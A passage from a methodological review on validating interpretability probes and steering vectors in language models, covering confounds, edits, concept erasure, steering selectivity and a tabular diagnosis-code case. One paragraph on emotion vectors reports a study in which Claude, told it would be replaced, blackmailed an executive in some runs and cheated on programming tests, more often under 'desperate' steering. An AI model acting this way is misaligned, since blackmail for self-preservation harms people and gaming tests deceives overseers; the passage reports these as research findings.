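A test for a confound must hold the label fixed, because otherwise any property that goes along with the concept, including its own vocabulary, will explain the probe's score. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a score for gratitude in online comments by measuring how much of its variation other properties explained. Length and punctuation explained only 2%, but "topic" explained 78%, which they took as a sign that the score was largely recoverable from confounds. However, they measured topic from the words of the comments, which include "thanks". Together with length and punctuation, these word features predicted the human gratitude labels with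 an AUROC of 0.966. Adding the score raised the AUROC to 0.983, so the score contained some information about the labels that the other features lacked.

Leakage can also mislead, because inputs with the same label can still differ in how strongly they express the concept. If longer stories tend to contain more intense envy, a good probe will give them higher scores even if it doesn't respond to length itself.

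### Counterfactual and placebo edits

Editing an input avoids this problem, provided the edit changes only the confound. Klein measures the result as a share of the gap between the classes:

shift = (average change in score when only the confound flips) / (average score with the concept − average score without it)

The shift is positive when the score moves towards the confound value that accompanied the concept in training. The gap is measured on test data in which the concept and the confound are unrelated. A shift of 1 means that changing the confound moves the score as far as changing the concept's class.

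The measures can disagree sharply even in simple cases. For the table, concept and confound are each 0 or 1 and match 90% of the time:

| Score | AUROC on all inputs | AUROC on disagreeing cases | Leakage | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept + 0.5 × confound | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Concept + 1.5 × confound | 0.99 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Confound | 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 | Undefined |

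Leakage reaches its maximum if the confound has any consistent effect, however small, because AUROC measures only the order of the scores, not the distance between them. The shift measures the size of the effect, but it is undefined in the last row, where the gap between the classes is zero. It is also unstable for weak probes, whose gap is close to zero, so Klein analyses only probes that predict the concept nearly as well as the best one.

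Any edit may move the score a little just by changing the wording, so researchers need placebo edits that change neither the concept nor the confound. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends paraphrases as placebos and prompts the paraphrasing model to change about the same fraction of the text as the real edit, since larger edits tend to have larger effects.

### Klein's experiment

Klein used these measures to find out whether equally accurate probes are equally sensitive to a confound. Four settings each pair a concept with one confound:

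- In restaurant reviews, the concept is the opinion of the service and the confound is the opinion of the food. People had written the edits, which change one opinion and keep the other.
- In short biographies, the concept is whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse, and the confound is gender. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names.
- In product reviews, the concept is negative sentiment and the confound is negation. The same model added or removed words like "not" while trying to preserve the opinion.
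- In the same kind of product reviews, the second confound is whether the writers refer to themselves. "Would recommend" became "I would recommend".

Klein ran the texts through two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and averaged the activations at each of seven layers. He then trained ten standard probes at each layer, 70 in all. One was a difference of means, five were logistic regressions with different penalties on large weights, and four used partial least squares, which finds a few directions that vary together with the label. None used labels for the confound. Each training sample had 2,000 texts, in which concept and confound matched 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

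Two language models judged whether the edits had worked. They received each pair of texts in random order, with no indication of which text had been edited or which property should have changed. An edit counted only if both models judged that the concept was unchanged and the confound had changed, with no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. For product reviews, a word list checked the confound, and both models also had to judge the opinion equally strong in the two texts.

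Klein tested the judges too. On restaurant reviews with human labels, 94% of accepted pairs were correct, compared with 83% of all pairs judged, although the judges rejected half of the correct edits. When Klein planted errors in accepted edits, at most 8% of reversed opinions passed both judges, but up to 18% of changes in the strength of an opinion did. One weakness is that gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the edits for biographies and product reviews, was also one of the judges. On its own, it accepted 58% to 68% of the changes in strength, so catching these changes depended mostly on the other judge.

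The table covers training data with 90% agreement. "Equivalent probes" are those whose AUROC was statistically within 0.01 of the best. The ranges show how far the confound edits shifted these probes' scores.

| Concept and confound | Accepted edits | Equivalent probes (Qwen, Gemma) | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 86 of 210 | 9, 8 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
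| Occupation and gender | 1,451 of 1,561 | 65, 61 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Sentiment and negation | 834 of 1,427 | 45, 60 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Sentiment and first person | 736 of 1,083 | 27, 49 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score of equally accurate Qwen probes by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap between good and bad service. For biographies, changing only the gender moved the score by 0.09 to 0.42 of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Nearly all the biography probes were tied for accuracy, so a researcher choosing by AUROC could have picked the most or least gender-sensitive one by chance. A higher AUROC does not reliably indicate a smaller shift either. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and the model.

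Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06. The food and gender effects are well above this range, but some of the negation effects are not. The comparison is less exact for restaurant reviews, where the human edits changed more text than the placebos did. The food effect also depends on which edits are included. Among probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC, Qwen's food effect ranged from 0.46 to 0.89 with accepted edits and from 0.61 to 1.15 with all edits.

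Checking only that a probe's score responds to its concept would not have exposed the problem. Edits that changed the opinion of the service moved the scores of the most accurate probes by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, as they should, but these probes differed widely in their sensitivity to food.

### Negation and first-person wording

Comparing the two confounds in product reviews helps separate the effect of the training data from that of ordinary language. In ordinary reviews, negation correlates with negative sentiment, while first-person wording is about equally common in negative (66%) and positive (68%) reviews. If probes picked up confounds because of their natural association with the concept, negation should have the larger effect.

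First-person wording had a larger effect than negation. With 90% agreement in the training data, the median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person wording and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Klein concludes that the correlation in the probe's training data causes the dependence, regardless of the natural association.

The two confounds differ less than the medians suggest. Compared with training with no correlation, the shift rose by 0.11 to 0.16 for first-person wording and by 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. Negation started from a slightly negative value, probably because removing a negation can sharpen an opinion, which raises the score for negative sentiment and partly cancels the learned effect. The evidence supports the conclusion that probes learn an artificial correlation at least as readily as a natural one, but not the conclusion that first-person wording is an especially strong confound.

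### Three repairs and their costs

The most thorough fix is to break the link between the concept and the confound in the training data. After Klein did this, the average shift for the most accurate probes was within 0.08 of zero for biographies and both kinds of product review. For restaurant reviews, where the directions for food and service overlap, the average shift fell only to between 0.02 and 0.28 with Qwen. Individual food edits still moved the service score up or down by a median of 0.25, although these movements largely cancelled out.

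The best AUROC for service fell from 0.966 to 0.924, but this overstates the loss in performance. Klein measured each figure on test data where the opinions of food and service agreed as often as in the training data, so the 0.966 partly reflects the opinion of the food. The larger loss is often in the number of examples. A balanced set drawn from the 100 stories in the envy example can keep only five for each combination of label and length, or 20 in all. Researchers usually have to find or write more examples of the rare combinations.

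Devbunova did this for the probe that classified prompts with a test-like layout as evaluations. Training on all four combinations of purpose and layout reduced the share of reformatted chat messages classified as evaluations from 94.5% to 7.2%. It also raised the probe's accuracy on a dialogue test's opening lines from 0% to 100%. However, the new test prompts came from the same four collections as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise the collections. Prompts from a fifth collection would provide a better test.

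Erasing the confound's direction allows researchers to keep correlated data. For biographies, Klein's method works as follows:

1. Subtract the average activations for female surgeons from those for male surgeons, and do the same for nurses.
2. Remove both of these directions from every activation vector.
3. Train a logistic regression on what remains.

With Qwen, this reduced the shift from 0.22 to 0.07 for gender and from 0.17 to 0.07 for first-person wording, with no meaningful loss of AUROC. For food, the shift fell from 0.83 to 0.34. Erasure can also remove part of the concept. If two directions have a cosine of c, removing one leaves √(1 − c²) of the other's length. Klein found cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 between service and food, so removing one would leave between 76% and 56% of the other's length. The remainder still sorted the reviews almost as well, with AUROC falling by only about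 0.01.

Erasing a confound rarely removes all of it from new data. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) uses LEACE, which removes all linear information about a property from the data it is fitted on, and notes that this guarantee does not extend to held-out documents. The paper therefore trains new linear and nonlinear classifiers on the edited vectors to see how much of the confound they can recover. Researchers who erase a confound should run the same check.

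The cheapest repair is to train many probes and choose the one with the highest AUROC on disagreeing cases. This needs confound labels on the development data, which researchers use for choosing between probes, but no edits. Each cell in the table gives the shift for Qwen and then for Gemma, averaged over three training samples with 90% agreement:

| Concept and confound | Chosen by overall AUROC | Chosen on disagreeing cases | Chosen on disagreeing cases, with erased probes included |
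|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

Choosing among standard probes lowered average AUROC by at most 0.012, or by at most 0.007 when erased probes were included. Some loss is inevitable on test data where the confound helps predict the label. The method could in principle select a probe that responds to the absence of the confound, because such a probe gets a perfect score on disagreeing cases. This did not happen here, since none of the average shifts in the table is clearly below zero, but the possibility is a reason to confirm the choice with edits.

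### Confounds that nobody has named

The three repairs and the last three tests work only for confounds that researchers have thought of, and they cannot think of every one. A surgeon probe that passes every test for gender may still respond to the length of the biography or the prestige of the hospitals it mentions. If researchers erase gender and retrain the probe, it may rely more on these other properties. Looking at a probe's false positives, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did with images, can suggest other confounds to test.

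A confound also can't always be edited separately. Klein tried replacing the religious or sexual group mentioned in online comments, but both judges accepted only 13% of the main set of edits. In a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple, for example, changing the group also changes the claim. Even among accepted negation edits, two other language models flagged 12% to 22% as having changed the opinion or a fact, or damaged the text.

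Klein's figures come from linear probes on two mid-sized language models, and other kinds of probe might behave differently. The experiment gives good reason not to rely on AUROC to judge sensitivity, but the shift of 0.22 for gender in these biographies is weak evidence of how large the shift would be in another collection.

### What construct validity asks of a label

Psychologists have faced a similar problem since at least the 1950s. Intelligence and openness to experience are constructs, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as theoretical quantities that nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. This includes convergent evidence that different measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant evidence that a measure can be told apart from measures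 of other things.

A concept label is also a measure, so it should meet the same demands before anyone trains a probe on it. Suppose GPT-4o labels a set of stories for envy and for sadness, and people rate the same stories for both. GPT-4o's envy labels should agree with the human envy ratings, and more closely than they agree with GPT-4o's sadness labels. If the two sets of GPT-4o labels agree best with each other, they probably reflect how GPT-4o responds to unhappy stories in general.

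Unreliable ratings limit how strongly any measure can correlate with them. Reliability is the share of the variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the stories. Even a perfect measure's correlation with the ratings cannot exceed the square root of that share. With a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, so a correlation of 0.7 would be a good result.

Published measures seldom meet these standards. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed computational measures of social concepts such as bias. Only one paper fully established that its measure agreed with an independent one, and none fully ruled out confounds. These ratings involve judgement, and Li and colleagues suggest that in future work independent raters score each paper twice. But a few disputed ratings could not explain such a large shortage of discriminant evidence.

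Independent labels matter most when the confound has influenced the annotators. Li and colleagues give the example of toxicity labels from people who mistake African American English for toxic language. A probe that responds to the dialect will agree with these labels, and comparing texts with the same label will not hold toxicity constant. On disagreeing cases, the probe is scored as correct when it repeats the annotators' mistakes. Detecting the problem requires new labels from people who know the dialect well.

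## What changing the activations adds to the evidence

Changing the activations can test whether the network uses what a probe has found, which the tests for confounds don't show. Researchers can remove a concept's direction from the activations and measure how much worse the network performs its task, or add the direction and see whether the output changes to match. Both results are evidence about whether the concept meets Freiesleben's condition that it must have a functional role in the network.

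### Removing a concept's directions

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT uses grammatical properties to predict words. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from every activation vector, and repeat with new probes until none does better than always giving the most common label.
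3. Measure how often BERT still predicts the right word.
4. Compare the damage with that from removing equally many random directions.
5. Give BERT the correct labels as an extra input, retrain its last step, and see whether accuracy recovers.

Removing information about twelve broad parts of speech from the last layer reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. A probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer, but removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%. BERT's last layer therefore contained information about where phrases begin that its word predictions did not depend on.

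This applies only to that layer, and to tests in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, phrase boundaries mattered somewhat more, especially in the middle layers. A network can use a property in its early layers and still retain traces of it in later ones.

Repeated removal also takes out a lot of other information. For grammatical relations between words, it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing that many random directions did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the procedure on three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that, for two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones.

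They then removed only the directions that separate each class's average from the average of the rest. This takes 12 directions for the broad parts of speech, compared with 240 for repeated removal. Accuracy fell to 86.9%, or to 90.2% with the erasure method LEACE, compared with about 94% when random directions were removed. BERT still uses part-of-speech information, but most of the original 32-point drop probably came from losing other information.

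Giving the labels back does not fully control for the loss of unrelated information. In the original study, it raised accuracy to 97.3%, above BERT's original accuracy, because the labels themselves help to predict words, and that gain can hide the loss. Elazar and colleagues also warn that the removed directions may represent properties that merely correlate with the label.

### Steering one concept and measuring the others

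Steering usually means adding a concept vector while the network runs:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering one concept leaves others unchanged. A grammar generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, positive and science. The grammar determines the labels, so they contain no annotator errors.

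The researchers repeated training sentences that were both positive and about science, which let them set the correlation between the two properties anywhere up to 1. The test data had no such correlation. They trained linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In the table, a "feature" is a probe's score or one direction of an autoencoder. Every row after the first describes the autoencoders.

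| Measure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | How closely the best single feature tracks each concept | Highest for probes, stable up to a training correlation of about 0.5, with a sharp fall from 0.9 |
| Disentanglement | Whether a feature helps to predict only one concept | High |
| Completeness | Whether one feature is enough to predict a concept | Low, with about ten features usually needed |
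| Informativeness | How well all the features together predict a concept | Nearly perfect |
| Explicitness | Whether a simple classifier can make the prediction | High |
| Steering selectivity | A feature's effect on its own concept, divided by its summed effects on unrelated ones | Averages of 0.25 to 0.84 |
| Independence | The effect on a concept of its own feature, divided by the summed effects of unrelated features | Averages of 0.23 to 0.76 |
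| Disjointness | Whether steering two features together has the sum of their separate effects | Almost exactly (R² of 0.98 to 1.00) |

The probes' stability up to 0.5 is less reassuring than it looks, because a probe can pick up a fair amount of a confound before its correlation with the concept drops noticeably. If the concept and the confound have equal variance and are uncorrelated in the test data, a score of concept + α × confound has a correlation of 1/√(1 + α²) with the concept. When α is 0.3, the correlation is still 0.96.

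The first five measures suggested that the autoencoders had separated the concepts well, apart from spreading each one over several features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective. For each concept, they took the autoencoder feature that tracked it best and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. New probes on the final layer then measured how far every concept had moved. (They did not steer with the probes' own directions, so the results apply to those only by analogy.)

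Steering moved the intended concept, but it also moved others. A selectivity of 1 means that the target moved as far as all the unrelated values combined. Each target has seven to nine unrelated values, such as "past tense" or "fantasy", so an average selectivity of 0.25 means that a typical unrelated value moved about half as far as the target. At a selectivity of 0.84, a typical one moved about 15% as far. Even the most selective single feature, at 1.29, moved the unrelated values a combined 78% as far as the target.

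Correlated training data cannot explain most of this, because average selectivity increased in four of six comparisons when the researchers raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9. The features that detect a concept in the input may differ from those that control it in the output, so the researchers also tried choosing features by their influence on the final probes. This produced larger effects but slightly lower selectivity.

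Some of the spillover may come from the measurement. The final probes scored at chance on concepts they were not trained for, but a score that mixes a concept with a weaker confound could also pass that check. Setting a feature to five times its maximum is also a strong intervention, so weaker steering might be more selective. Researchers would still need to measure several concepts in either case, because all of these interventions would have looked successful if they had measured only the target.

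The disjointness result rules out another explanation, that features change one another's effects. Suppose steering "science" raises the score for positive sentiment by 1 and steering "past tense" raises it by 0.5. Steering both then raises it by about 1.5, so the features do not interact even though both affect sentiment. Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing that two features are separate inside the network does not establish that they control separate things in its output.

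### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the emotion vectors they had built from stories. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the activations' typical size raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to 0%. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, changing the strength of the "desperate" vector from −10% to +10% raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%.

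These large effects show that the direction influences the network's behaviour. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so how pleasant an emotion is cannot explain the result on its own. But "desperate" may not be the right name for the direction. The words this vector promotes most directly include "urgent" and "bankrupt", and in one blackmail transcript the assistant has seven minutes left. A vector for urgency might have a similar effect. One could check by building a vector from stories about people in a cheerful hurry and steering with it.

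### Why an intervention does not validate a label

When envy stories are mostly long and the others mostly short, as in the earlier example, the difference of means also contains part of the length direction. Steering with this vector could make a network's stories longer as well as more envious. Someone who rated the stories only for envy would count this as a success. Removing the vector would damage whatever depends on envy or length.

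Bad labels are harder to detect by changing the activations. Suppose GPT-4o mislabels general discontent as envy in the training stories. A vector for discontent will then produce discontented stories. If GPT-4o also judges the output, it will label them as envious, and the intervention will appear to confirm the wrong label.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give a real case of a vector that mixes a concept with something else. They gave language models example pairs such as "hot" and "cold", and recorded the output of a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They chose the heads with the largest effect on the models' answers. Averaging those outputs over prompts gave a vector for "antonym", which they added while Llama 3.1 70B completed a different prompt ending in "salty":

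| Format of the prompts behind the vector | Largest increase in probability |
|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", by 56 percentage points |
| French word pairs | The beginning of a French word, by 31 points |
| English multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, by 53 points |

A researcher with only the English word pairs could reasonably have called this an antonym vector. The format influenced the vector so strongly partly because these vectors are plain averages, with no comparison group to cancel what all the prompts share. Opiełka and colleagues also built vectors from heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept in every format. These raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from. Across the study, they steered less strongly but more consistently than the first kind, and the two kinds shared almost no heads. The direction with the largest effect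 can therefore represent the concept less cleanly than one with a smaller effect.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studied a small Llama model that never recognised a contradiction. A steering vector seemed to fix this, raising accuracy on contradictions from 0% to 100%. But the same vector also made the model answer "contradiction" to valid inferences, reducing its accuracy on them from 99.6% to 40.4%. The results for weaker steering are inconsistent, because the text reports that no strength works while the printed figures show perfect accuracy at three lower settings.

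The drop shows that the vector didn't generally repair the model's reasoning, at least at the strength tested. A true contradiction vector should also make valid inferences look like contradictions, so the drop doesn't show that this vector lacks the concept. It is more informative that adding the vector only at the answer word had the full effect, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning had none. The vector therefore probably just made a particular word more likely.

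Interventions trained to produce a particular effect need even more caution. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched for a direction along which swapping values between two sentences would make the subject's gender control the verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". The search succeeded, even though English has no such rule, by combining a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects with an unrelated one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

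The same method found an apparent "carry the one" feature for two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping its value changed the tens digit as expected, but removing the two dimensions involved only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Sutter and colleagues note that networks can compensate for missing parts, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model hardly uses the feature for ordinary addition. They speculate that linear probes could have similar problems. A difference of means carries less of this risk because it isn't trained to change the output.

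Steering also cannot identify a single correct vector. Some directions have no effect on later layers, so adding one of them to a vector doesn't change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, added random perpendicular directions to vectors for traits such as politeness. The ratings of the output moved by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. The argument is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it, because the differences would also be small if none of the vectors had much effect. In one comparison, two sentiment vectors pointing in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) gave similar results, which is easier to explain if neither had much effect.

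### Tests that would support the name

An intervention should change its target and leave other properties alone, so researchers have to score both. *RAVEL* (2024) takes a weighted average of the two scores. With equal weights, an intervention that does nothing would score 0.5, because it leaves everything else alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) uses the harmonic mean, 2 × C × S / (C + S), where C is how completely the intervention changes the target and S is how well it preserves other properties. An intervention that does nothing scores 0 on this measure, and one with C = 0.9 and S = 0.3 scores 0.45.

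For a vector called "envy", the following results together would make a good case for the name:

| Test | Result that supports "envy" | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the input | The score follows envy when length and discontent stay fixed | The probe detects a confound |
| Remove the direction | Judgements about envy suffer more than after random removal, and other tasks do not | The network does not use the direction, or the removal does general damage |
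| Add the direction | Envy increases, while length and general unpleasantness barely change | The direction mixes several properties |
| Use a vector from one source or format in another | The effect stays the same | The vector depends on quirks of its source |
| Reverse the question, so that envy calls for "no" | The answer moves towards "no" | The vector promotes the word "yes" |
| Have people who did not label the training data rate the output | They see envy and can tell it from discontent | The labeller and the judge share a mistake |

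The input-edit tests require a list of plausible confounds, and Klein regards passing them as necessary evidence for a name, not proof of it. Researchers can use the same list in steering by building a vector for each rival concept, such as discontent or sadness, and adding each at the same strength. If the discontent vector raises independent ratings of envy as much as the envy vector does, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the name "envy".

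## A worked case: hospital diagnosis codes and a tabular model

Two papers from 2026 show how much a finding about concepts in a network can depend on the labels and scoring. In January, Knauer and Rodner searched TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, for neurons that respond to particular diagnoses. In April, Knauer and colleagues turned this kind of search into an interactive program, ConceptTracer, and demonstrated it, again on emergency-department data. Both papers report interpretable neurons, but for different diagnoses.

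### Patients, network and concepts

*MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) contains records of about 425,000 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) turned an earlier release into prediction tasks with 64 inputs known at triage, the first assessment on arrival. The inputs include age, vital signs, main complaints, earlier hospital use and earlier illnesses. Knauer and Rodner used four tasks: predicting death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of those two ("critical outcome"), and admission to hospital.

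TabPFN is trained on artificial tables before it is given any patient data. To use it, a researcher supplies labelled rows from a new table and the rows to be predicted, and the network makes its predictions without changing its weights. Anything it represents about heart failure must therefore come from those rows. On the four tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.88, about as good as that of the best models Xie and colleagues tested.

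Knauer and Rodner gave the network between 512 rows (for death in hospital) and 10,000 rows (for admission). They recorded 192 neurons at each of 12 layers, or 2,304 in all.

The concepts were codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), at three levels. For example, the detailed code R570 is cardiogenic shock, the mid-level group R57 is shock of any kind, and the letter R covers symptoms and signs in general. The January paper lists 5,684 detailed codes, 1,239 mid-level groups and 24 letters. ConceptTracer's filtered sets have 354, 282 and 24, respectively.

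### How the two papers score a neuron

Both papers start from the mutual information between a neuron's activation and a concept label, but they turn it into a saliency score in different ways. The January paper uses the neuron's rank:

saliency = −ln(share of all neurons with at least as much mutual information about the concept)

The best of the 2,304 neurons scores ln 2,304 = 7.74, a neuron in the middle scores 0.69, and the worst scores 0. ConceptTracer uses the normalised mutual information itself. In both papers, selectivity is the neuron's saliency for one concept divided by the sum of its saliencies for all concepts.

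Ranking doesn't show how much information the neurons carry. Suppose the best neuron for transport accidents has a normalised score of 0.01 and the best one for heart failure has 0.15. The January measure gives both neurons 7.74, while ConceptTracer's measure gives the heart failure neuron a much higher score.

The papers also test significance differently. Knauer and Rodner derive a formula for what would happen if no neuron had a special link to any concept. With C concepts, the chance that one of them takes a share of at least s is then

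p = (1 − s)^(C − 1)

Knauer and Rodner take the smaller of this value and the p-value for saliency (the share inside the logarithm above), then multiply it by 2 × 2,304 × C to correct for all the pairs they searched. Saliency can never be significant by itself under this rule, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/2,304, which the correction turns into 2C, or 48 with 24 concepts. They acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the result.

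ConceptTracer uses a permutation test instead. The test shuffles the labels among the patients many times, recomputes the score each time, and counts how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. This works better for rare diagnoses because shuffling keeps the number of cases the same, and so reproduces the noise that comes from having only a few.

### Set size and level

Take a neuron with a normalised score of 0.20 on one concept and 0.05 on every other. Its selectivity depends heavily on how many others there are:

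| Concepts in the set | Calculation | Selectivity | Selectivity × number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.20 / (0.20 + 23 × 0.05) | 0.148 | 3.6 |
| 282 | 0.20 / (0.20 + 281 × 0.05) | 0.014 | 4.0 |
| 354 | 0.20 / (0.20 + 353 × 0.05) | 0.011 | 4.0 |

Every row describes the same neuron, yet its selectivity is 13 times higher among 24 letters than among 354 detailed codes. Knauer and Rodner note that smaller sets tend to give higher values. Comparing raw selectivity across levels would therefore suggest that TabPFN is more selective for broad categories than for narrow ones, regardless of how the network behaves. The last column mostly removes this problem by comparing the neuron with one that spreads its score evenly, which would have a value of 1 in that column.

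Filtering the codes also raises selectivity. The example neuron's selectivity would be 0.0007 with all 5,684 detailed codes, so cutting the list to 354 would raise it sixteenfold. The real increase is probably smaller, because many of the dropped codes may have had scores well below 0.05.

Related codes cause a separate problem that multiplying by the number of concepts does not fix. If a neuron responded equally to five heart-failure codes and to nothing else, its selectivity for each code would be only 0.20. Its selectivity for a single broader concept covering all five would be 1. Low selectivity for detailed codes can therefore mean that the neuron responds to a concept slightly broader than any code on the list.

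### The January results

For each task, Knauer and Rodner kept the neuron-concept pairs that no other pair beat on both saliency and selectivity. They rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1 and reported the pair with the highest sum. The ranks below are derived from the published saliency scores.

| Task | Neuron | Concept | Rank for that concept | Selectivity | p-value | Most closely related inputs |
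|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | 113, layer 12 | Q, congenital malformations | 5th | 0.73 | 0.0000021 | Intensive-care admissions in the past year, heart rate, hypothyroidism |
| Admission to hospital | 49, layer 8 | V, transport accidents | 7th | 0.62 | 0.0057 | Hospitalisations in the past three months, oxygen saturation, severity index |
| Death in hospital | 78, layer 9 | V, transport accidents | 7th | 0.53 | 0.89 | Emergency visits in the past month, breathing rate, dementia |
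| Critical outcome | 62, layer 1 | V, transport accidents | 1st | 0.30 | 1.00 | Emergency visits in the past three months, pain, irregular heartbeat |

Knauer and Rodner conclude that some neurons are moderately selective for high-level concepts and that a simple search can sometimes find them. They write that no neuron qualifies as a "grandmother cell", one that responds almost exclusively to a single concept. They suggest that death may depend on many interacting factors, which would explain why that task gave no significant result.

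The search also scored higher than two kinds of sparse probe on saliency and selectivity. It could not have scored lower, because it searched exhaustively for the best values of those two measures, while the probes picked from the same 2,304 neurons by other criteria.

The p-values do not match the stated number of concepts. With 24 concepts, the formula gives about 0.003 for death in hospital, which would count as significant, but the paper prints 0.89. The printed values fit about 20 concepts for intensive care, 18 for admission and 16 for death. The reason may be that a letter with no cases among the analysed patients drops out of the calculation. But admission, the task with the largest sample, would then have fewer letters than intensive care, which is odd.

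A more serious problem is the assumption that a neuron's ranks for different diagnoses are independent. Neuron 113 has a saliency of 6.13 and a selectivity of 0.73, so its saliencies for all the other concepts add up to only 2.3. If its ranks were random, those saliencies would average 1 and add up to about 20. The neuron is selective largely because it carries unusually little information about the other concepts.

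Neurons like this could produce the result by chance. Suppose that 230 of the 2,304 neurons carry little information about any common diagnosis, and that ranks for a rare diagnosis are mostly noise. Each of the 230 has a 5 in 2,304 chance of ranking in the top five for the rare diagnosis, so on average about 0.5 of them will. With two or three rare diagnoses on the list, we should expect the search to find at least one such neuron. The formula would still give it a p-value of around two in a million. Knauer and Rodner list the independence assumption as a limitation, but the size of the possible error makes the two significant results hard to rely on.

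### Why the concepts differ between the papers

ConceptTracer's highlighted concepts include mental disorders, obesity and heart failure, none of which appears in the January table. Several things changed at once:

| | January paper | ConceptTracer |
|---|---|---|
| Network | TabPFN 2.0.9 | TabPFN 2.5 |
| Saliency | Rank among neurons | Normalised mutual information |
| Selectivity | Share of summed rank scores | Share of summed information scores |
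| Concepts, from detailed to broad | 5,684, 1,239 and 24 | 354, 282 and 24 |
| Significance | Formula that assumes independence | Permutation test |
| Way of finding pairs | One automatic choice per task | Interactive exploration |

Any of these changes could have contributed. The change from ranks to amounts of information is a plausible cause, because it favours diagnoses that the network can easily infer from its inputs, and heart failure should be easier to infer than a car crash. But the newer network may represent patients differently, and filtering changes which pairs can stand out.

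Researchers could separate these explanations by making one change at a time. Applying both scoring methods to the same stored activations would take the least compute, because it needs no new runs of the network. If transport accidents score highest with the rank-based method and heart failure scores highest with the information-based method, the choice of method explains most of the difference.

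### What the diagnosis codes record

The network receives what the staff know at triage, while the codes describe the whole visit. According to Johnson and colleagues, trained coders assign up to nine codes per visit for billing after the patient has left the emergency department. (Knauer and Rodner don't name the table they used, but they analysed both patients who went home and those who were admitted, so they probably used the emergency department's own codes.) A test two hours after arrival may reveal heart failure that nothing at triage suggested. A low score for that diagnosis could then simply mean that the inputs lacked the information.

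Most visits have far fewer than nine codes. MIMIC's *The diagnosis table* gives 899,050 rows, or about two per visit. A patient who comes in with a broken wrist and also has diabetes, obesity and depression may well leave with codes for the wrist alone. A 0 in table B therefore often means that nobody billed for the condition, even though the patient may have it.

Published audits give a rough idea of how accurate such codes are. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 studies that compared codes with a better source, usually the medical chart. In the middle half of the results, 44.0% to 91.4% of patients with a condition had the code for it, and 59.4% to 91.1% of patients with the code had the condition. Most of the studies used hospital-stay records or insurance claims, and only six used emergency-department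 records.

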